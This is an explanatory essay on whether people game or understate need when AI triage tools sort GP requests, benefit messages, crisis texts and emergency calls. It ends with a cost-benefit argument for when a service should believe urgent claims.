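In the best-known case of patients "gaming" a medical chatbot, nobody measured any gaming. In 2017, eight NHS bodies that paid for health care in north-west London considered an app from Babylon Health. Its symptom checker asked patients about their illness, and the NHS bodies hoped it would reduce visits to general practitioners (GPs). They held six focus groups in September and planned a later pilot in about 16 practices, according to HSJ, a trade journal for health managers.

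A board paper dated 25 October said that patients in a test had "effectively manipulated the system in order to secure GP appointments". The commissioners later called this incorrect and amended the paper. The new version described concerns from the focus groups that patients might use the app mainly because they believed it would get them an appointment faster, and that some might game the symptom checker to get one. The board concluded that the checker was unlikely to reduce demand and decided not to go ahead with the pilot.

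Babylon called the original paper "factually incorrect and deeply misleading" and pointed out that no pilot had taken place. It also told HSJ it had no assurance that anyone had carried out robust user tests. But Pulse's *Babylon GP appointment app raises fears of patients ‘gaming’ system* quotes a joint statement in which Babylon and two partner organisations agreed that patients had been more interested in faster access than in the symptom checker.

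The Independent's *GP patients expected to overplay symptoms on NHS chatbot* opens by claiming that patients admitted they would exaggerate. The commissioners' spokesperson, quoted in the article, said only that some people had indicated they would try to use the app to get an appointment quicker. A patient could do that while answering every question honestly.

The commissioners still had reason to worry. According to Pulse, the app could book a patient directly into a video consultation if her answers suggested she needed one. A patient sent to a pharmacy instead could, in principle, start again and report worse symptoms. But the focus groups could show only what people expected, not how many patients would do this or how much longer others would wait.

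### Requests to see a doctor

Several AI systems now sort requests to GP surgeries in England. One of them, Rapid Health's Smart Triage, lets patients book through the NHS App at any time of day instead of waiting for staff to sort their requests. According to NHS Innovation Accelerator's *24/7 GP appointment booking is now live in the NHS App*, patients who need an appointment can choose from an average of 61 slots, and they typically pick one three to seven days ahead. If earlier slots were among those on offer, many patients passed up faster care, which suggests they had little reason to exaggerate.

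Healthcare Management's *AI smart triage GP booking system integrated with the NHS App* reports that the average wait fell from 11 days to 3 at practices using Smart Triage. Reordering a queue can't usually shorten the average wait that much, so the gain more likely came from sending some patients elsewhere or filling appointments that would have gone unused. The average also doesn't show whether the patients who needed help most got it sooner.

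The same caution applies to the triage tool that the NHS is adding to its app. Newton (2026) reports in *AI triage tool cuts GP phone queue by nearly a third* that the number of people queuing by phone fell by 29% at a Sussex practice that tried the tool. Some of those people may have joined the queue through the app instead. Stan (2026) reports in *NHS App gets AI triage in GBP 10bn tech overhaul* that health leaders have questioned the evidence for the tool.

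Researchers at the University of Manchester designed a randomised trial that should provide better evidence. They planned to recruit at least 40 general practices that already used an online form called Patchs and give half of them an AI feature that reads what patients write and flags urgent and emergency requests. Staff see the flags, and patients get advice, such as going to an emergency department. The main outcome is the share of urgent and emergency requests that practices complete late. The trial was due to finish in April 2026, but its registry entry, ISRCTN's *AI triage in general practice* (2024), lists no results.

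That outcome will show whether patients with urgent needs get help sooner, but it leaves out routine requests, so it can't show whether exaggeration pushes honest patients with routine needs further back. Practices in the comparison group can also ask for the AI feature during the trial, which could make the feature's effect look smaller.

*Triage Accuracy and the Safety of User-Initiated Symptom Assessment* compared the advice of Omaolo, a Finnish symptom checker, with a nurse's assessment in 877 real cases. For every 100 suitable recommendations, the software gave 25 that rated the need for care too high and 22 that rated it too low. The researchers still classed 97.6% of its assessments as safe, so they considered most of the low ratings harmless. But a comparison with a nurse can't show whether an error came from the software's rules or from patients overstating or understating their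 symptoms.

### Messages from people at risk

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions uses AI to look for benefit claimants who may be in danger. People on Universal Credit, the main benefit for those of working age, can write to their case managers in an online journal. The department runs a model on about 2 million of these messages a month, and any that may indicate a risk of harm appear in red on the case manager's screen.

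According to the Department for Work and Pensions' *Urgent Journal Messages*, the model searches for particular words and phrases, gives each a weight, and flags the message if the estimated chance that it is urgent passes a threshold. Staff used to add these flags by hand, which took more than 24 hours. Case managers still review every message, so a flag changes only the order in which people get replies.

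In 2024, the model flagged 79.7% of urgent messages, but only 15.3% of the messages it flagged were urgent. For every 1,000 urgent messages, it missed 203 and flagged about 4,400 others that were not urgent. A case manager therefore had to read six or seven flagged messages, on average, to find an urgent one.

These false alarms don't measure exaggeration, because a claimant who mentions a relative's suicide while explaining a missed appointment may trigger a flag without asking for priority.

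The figure for missed messages may be too low. The department trained the model on flags from staff who had looked only at messages containing certain key words, so an urgent message without those words could count as non-urgent in the data. If the department measured the model's 2024 performance against similar flags, the figure would leave out some of the messages the model missed.

The Department for Work and Pensions uses a second system to scan about 25,000 letters and other documents a day, including handwritten ones, for signs of eight kinds of vulnerability, such as domestic abuse or a risk of suicide. It produces a daily list of people who may need urgent help, which staff check before passing it on. The department's *Whitemail Insights and Vulnerability Scanner* gives no error rates. Before deployment, the developers tested the system on at least 15 invented documents for each kind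 of vulnerability, some public examples and two real letters with the personal details removed, which is very little for a system that scans so much post. Staff then reviewed its output daily and adjusted its thresholds.

Cerebral published much more detailed results. Its software first picks out messages that contain any of 275 words and phrases common in crisis messages. A statistical model then estimates how likely each of those messages is to describe a crisis, and the software posts the likely ones in a Slack channel for specialists. The software found about 97% of the crises, and about a third of its alerts were false alarms.

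Before Cerebral introduced the software, patients waited over 9 hours on average for a response. Afterwards, the daily median time before a specialist reviewed a crisis message was 8 to 13 minutes. An average and a median are not strictly comparable, but the difference is far too large for this to explain. Most of the remaining delay arose because the software ran only once every ten minutes. Specialists usually dealt with an alert within about a minute.

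Crisis Text Line, an American charity whose volunteers answer text messages, ranks people by their opening messages. On 1 December 2017, a popular Instagram post brought it a record number of texters. One wrote that they had just taken an overdose. The software moved that person to the top of the queue, and a counsellor replied within 20 seconds, according to Crisis Text Line's *Detecting Crisis*. The charity reported that its model identified 86% of people at severe and imminent risk of suicide.

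Crisis Text Line's *Embracing AI to Save Lives* reports that a machine learning model produced 52% fewer false alarms and missed 13% fewer people at risk than the charity's first system. Swaminathan and colleagues report that such a model cut the median wait for high-risk texters from 8 minutes to 3. These figures don't show how much longer everyone else waited.

Most of these systems are simple by current standards. The department considered large language models for the journal but doesn't use them. A newer model would probably misread fewer messages, but it still couldn't tell from the words alone whether the writer was telling the truth.

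### Calls that software can finish

AI can also relieve call-takers by handling callers who don't need a person. In Arlington County, Virginia, about 70% of the calls to the emergency communications centre in 2022 were not emergencies. Many came from people asking about towed cars or reporting fire alarms that were out of service. Kane's *Use of AI for Non-Emergency Call Diversion in PSAPs* describes software that now answers the non-emergency line and asks why the person is calling. If it recognises the reason, it offers to text a link to the right web page. Anyone who declines joins the queue for a call-taker.

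The software redirected an average of 285 calls a day between May 2024 and February 2025. The centre handled 22,167 fewer administrative calls in the first half of 2024 than in the first half of 2022, but some of that drop may be because the county had also hired a company to take tow notifications. In San Diego County, a similar system diverted almost 20% of non-emergency calls from dispatchers in its first week, according to Police1.

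New Orleans uses AI on its emergency line, but only for car crashes. The city gets 20 or more calls about each crash, its 911 director said in Audacy's *New Orleans 911 using AI to handle some calls*. The software answers only when every operator is busy and the call comes from within 200 metres of a crash already reported, according to *No, New Orleans 911 is NOT replacing humans with AI* (2026) by OPCD, the city's 911 agency. It asks whether the person is calling about that crash. Any answer other than "yes" sends the caller back to the queue for a human operator.

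In both places, a caller can reach a person by saying "no", and nobody checks whether the answer is true. This is close to an honour policy, and it probably works because most callers have little to gain by lying. Someone looking for her car gets what she wants faster from the link, and a driver who has passed a crash only wants to know that help is coming.

### People who say too little

A service that sorts people by their words can do more harm to those who understate their need, though exaggeration gets most of the attention. Archer and colleagues heard about both in their interviews near Bristol. One patient said she had to "bend" the online form to make it work, and that she seemed to get an appointment when she wrote that she was having a hard time. She may well have been having a hard time, so she could have been learning what the surgery responded to rather than lying about her condition.

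Other patients don't know what to write. A practitioner in a very deprived area said that some people there couldn't read or write well, or spoke little English, and were probably missing out because they didn't know how to make their case. Most practitioners found it hard to judge risk when a patient gave little information, and some said that such patients might not be seen quickly enough. One woman in her seventies waited four days for a reply before realising she had never submitted the form.

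Some people hold back before they reach the form. *How do primary care consultation dynamics affect the timeliness of cancer diagnosis* reports that patients first decide whether a symptom is serious enough to bother a GP. Those who ask for help must describe the symptom by phone or in writing, and their description can leave out clues that a doctor would notice in person.

AI could make this problem worse or better, depending on which signals it uses. Cerebral's software missed some crisis messages because phrases such as "tired of being alive" and "not feeling okay" weren't on its list. Crisis Text Line, however, found many words that were stronger signs of high risk than "suicide". A model that has learned from past conversations may identify someone in danger who never says so, while a rule based on people's own claims of urgency would miss them. Dramatic wording can also change a medical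 model's advice in unexpected directions, so it won't always move a patient up the queue.

### Where the five conditions hold

None of these services has enough staff to help everyone at once. Their software responds to what people say, and making a claim takes almost no effort. The services differ mainly in how easily staff can check a claim and how much a person could gain by exaggerating.

| Service | What could expose a false claim | Reason to exaggerate |
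|---|---|---|
| Online requests to a GP | A phone call beforehand, or an examination once the patient has the appointment | Strong for many patients |
| Universal Credit messages | A case manager who reads the message and checks the account | A faster reply |
| Letters to the benefits department | Staff who review the letter | Weak, since the scan doesn't affect payments |
| Crisis messages | A conversation with a specialist or counsellor | Weak for most people |
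| Non-emergency calls in Arlington | A conversation with a call-taker | Weak, since the link is often quicker |
| Crash calls in New Orleans | The caller's location, in part | Weak |

The last column is a judgement based on how each service works. Only the GP requests have direct evidence, from the Bristol interviews, that some people exaggerate to be seen sooner. They are also the only clear case in which all five conditions hold, and only when staff don't phone the patient first.

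The model that flags messages in the Universal Credit journal responds to particular words, so claimants who learned which words turn a message red could add them to an ordinary question about a late payment. Case managers can remove a flag once they have read the message, so the claimant would gain only a quicker first look.

An examination exposes some false claims better than others. A doctor can take a patient's temperature but can't measure her pain. Similarly, a case manager can look up whether a payment has gone out, but not whether a claimant feels safe at home. By the time the doctor examines a patient, someone else has already lost the appointment. If the doctor finds nothing seriously wrong, that doesn't prove the patient exaggerated, because she may have been sincerely frightened.

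### Why a service might believe people anyway

Even if many claims are false, a service may do better to believe them when missing a real emergency is much worse than responding to a false one. Suppose a needless urgent response does 1 unit of harm and a missed emergency does *K* units. If the chance that a claim is true is *p*, believing it does (1 − *p*) units of harm on average, and ignoring it does *pK*. Believing is better when

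*p* > 1/(1 + *K*).

At Cerebral, Swaminathan and colleagues asked six clinicians, business leaders and data scientists how many false alarms they would be willing to review to avoid missing one crisis. After discussing the answers, the group settled on 20. That gives a threshold of 1/21, or 4.8%, so a specialist should look at any message with at least a one-in-21 chance of being a crisis. (The software actually used a cutoff of 1%, which did the least harm in the researchers' data. The model's low estimates were probably too low.)

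The same reasoning can justify the many false alarms in the Universal Credit journal. On average, the flags do more good than harm if missing an urgent message is at least 5.5 times as bad as a needless flag.

Suppose a surgery receives 1,000 requests, 50 of them emergencies, and every patient with an emergency says so. If the others overstate their need as often as people did in Thami's experiment when claims were free, 466 of them will also claim an emergency. About 10% of the claims are then true, roughly twice the threshold of 4.8%. If a missed emergency is 20 times as bad as a wasted appointment, ignoring all the claims does as much harm as 1,000 wasted appointments, while believing them all wastes 466.

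NHS 111, England's telephone and online advice service, may also send patients to a higher level of care than they need as a precaution when it has limited information, according to Shaw and colleagues. They say an evaluation should also measure how this affects demand on the services that receive those patients.

That demand is the main weakness of the argument, because the formula treats a wasted appointment as a small, fixed loss. If the surgery has only 100 urgent appointments and gives them out at random among the 516 people who claim an emergency, about 40 of the 50 people with real emergencies won't get one. A needless appointment then does far more than 1 unit of harm, since a patient with a real emergency may have needed it.

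The surgery could instead respond to each claim with a three-minute phone call. Calling all 516 people would take about 26 hours of staff time, or a full day for three or four people. If the calls reliably identified the 50 emergencies, the surgery could see them all and still have half its urgent appointments left. Cerebral can likewise accept weak evidence because a specialist there can usually dismiss a false alarm quickly.

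Patients who understate their need would still be at risk. Even if 10 of the 50 people with emergencies don't say so, only about 2% of the requests that don't claim an emergency are emergencies. That is below the threshold, so the surgery wouldn't phone these patients unless it considered a missed emergency about 50 times as bad as a needless call. Someone therefore has to read the requests that the software doesn't flag, as staff at Cerebral and the benefits department do.

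If believing claims eventually led all 1,000 patients to make one, 5% of the claims would be true, still just above the threshold. But the surgery would then have to make 50 hours of calls, and the claims wouldn't help it decide whom to phone first.
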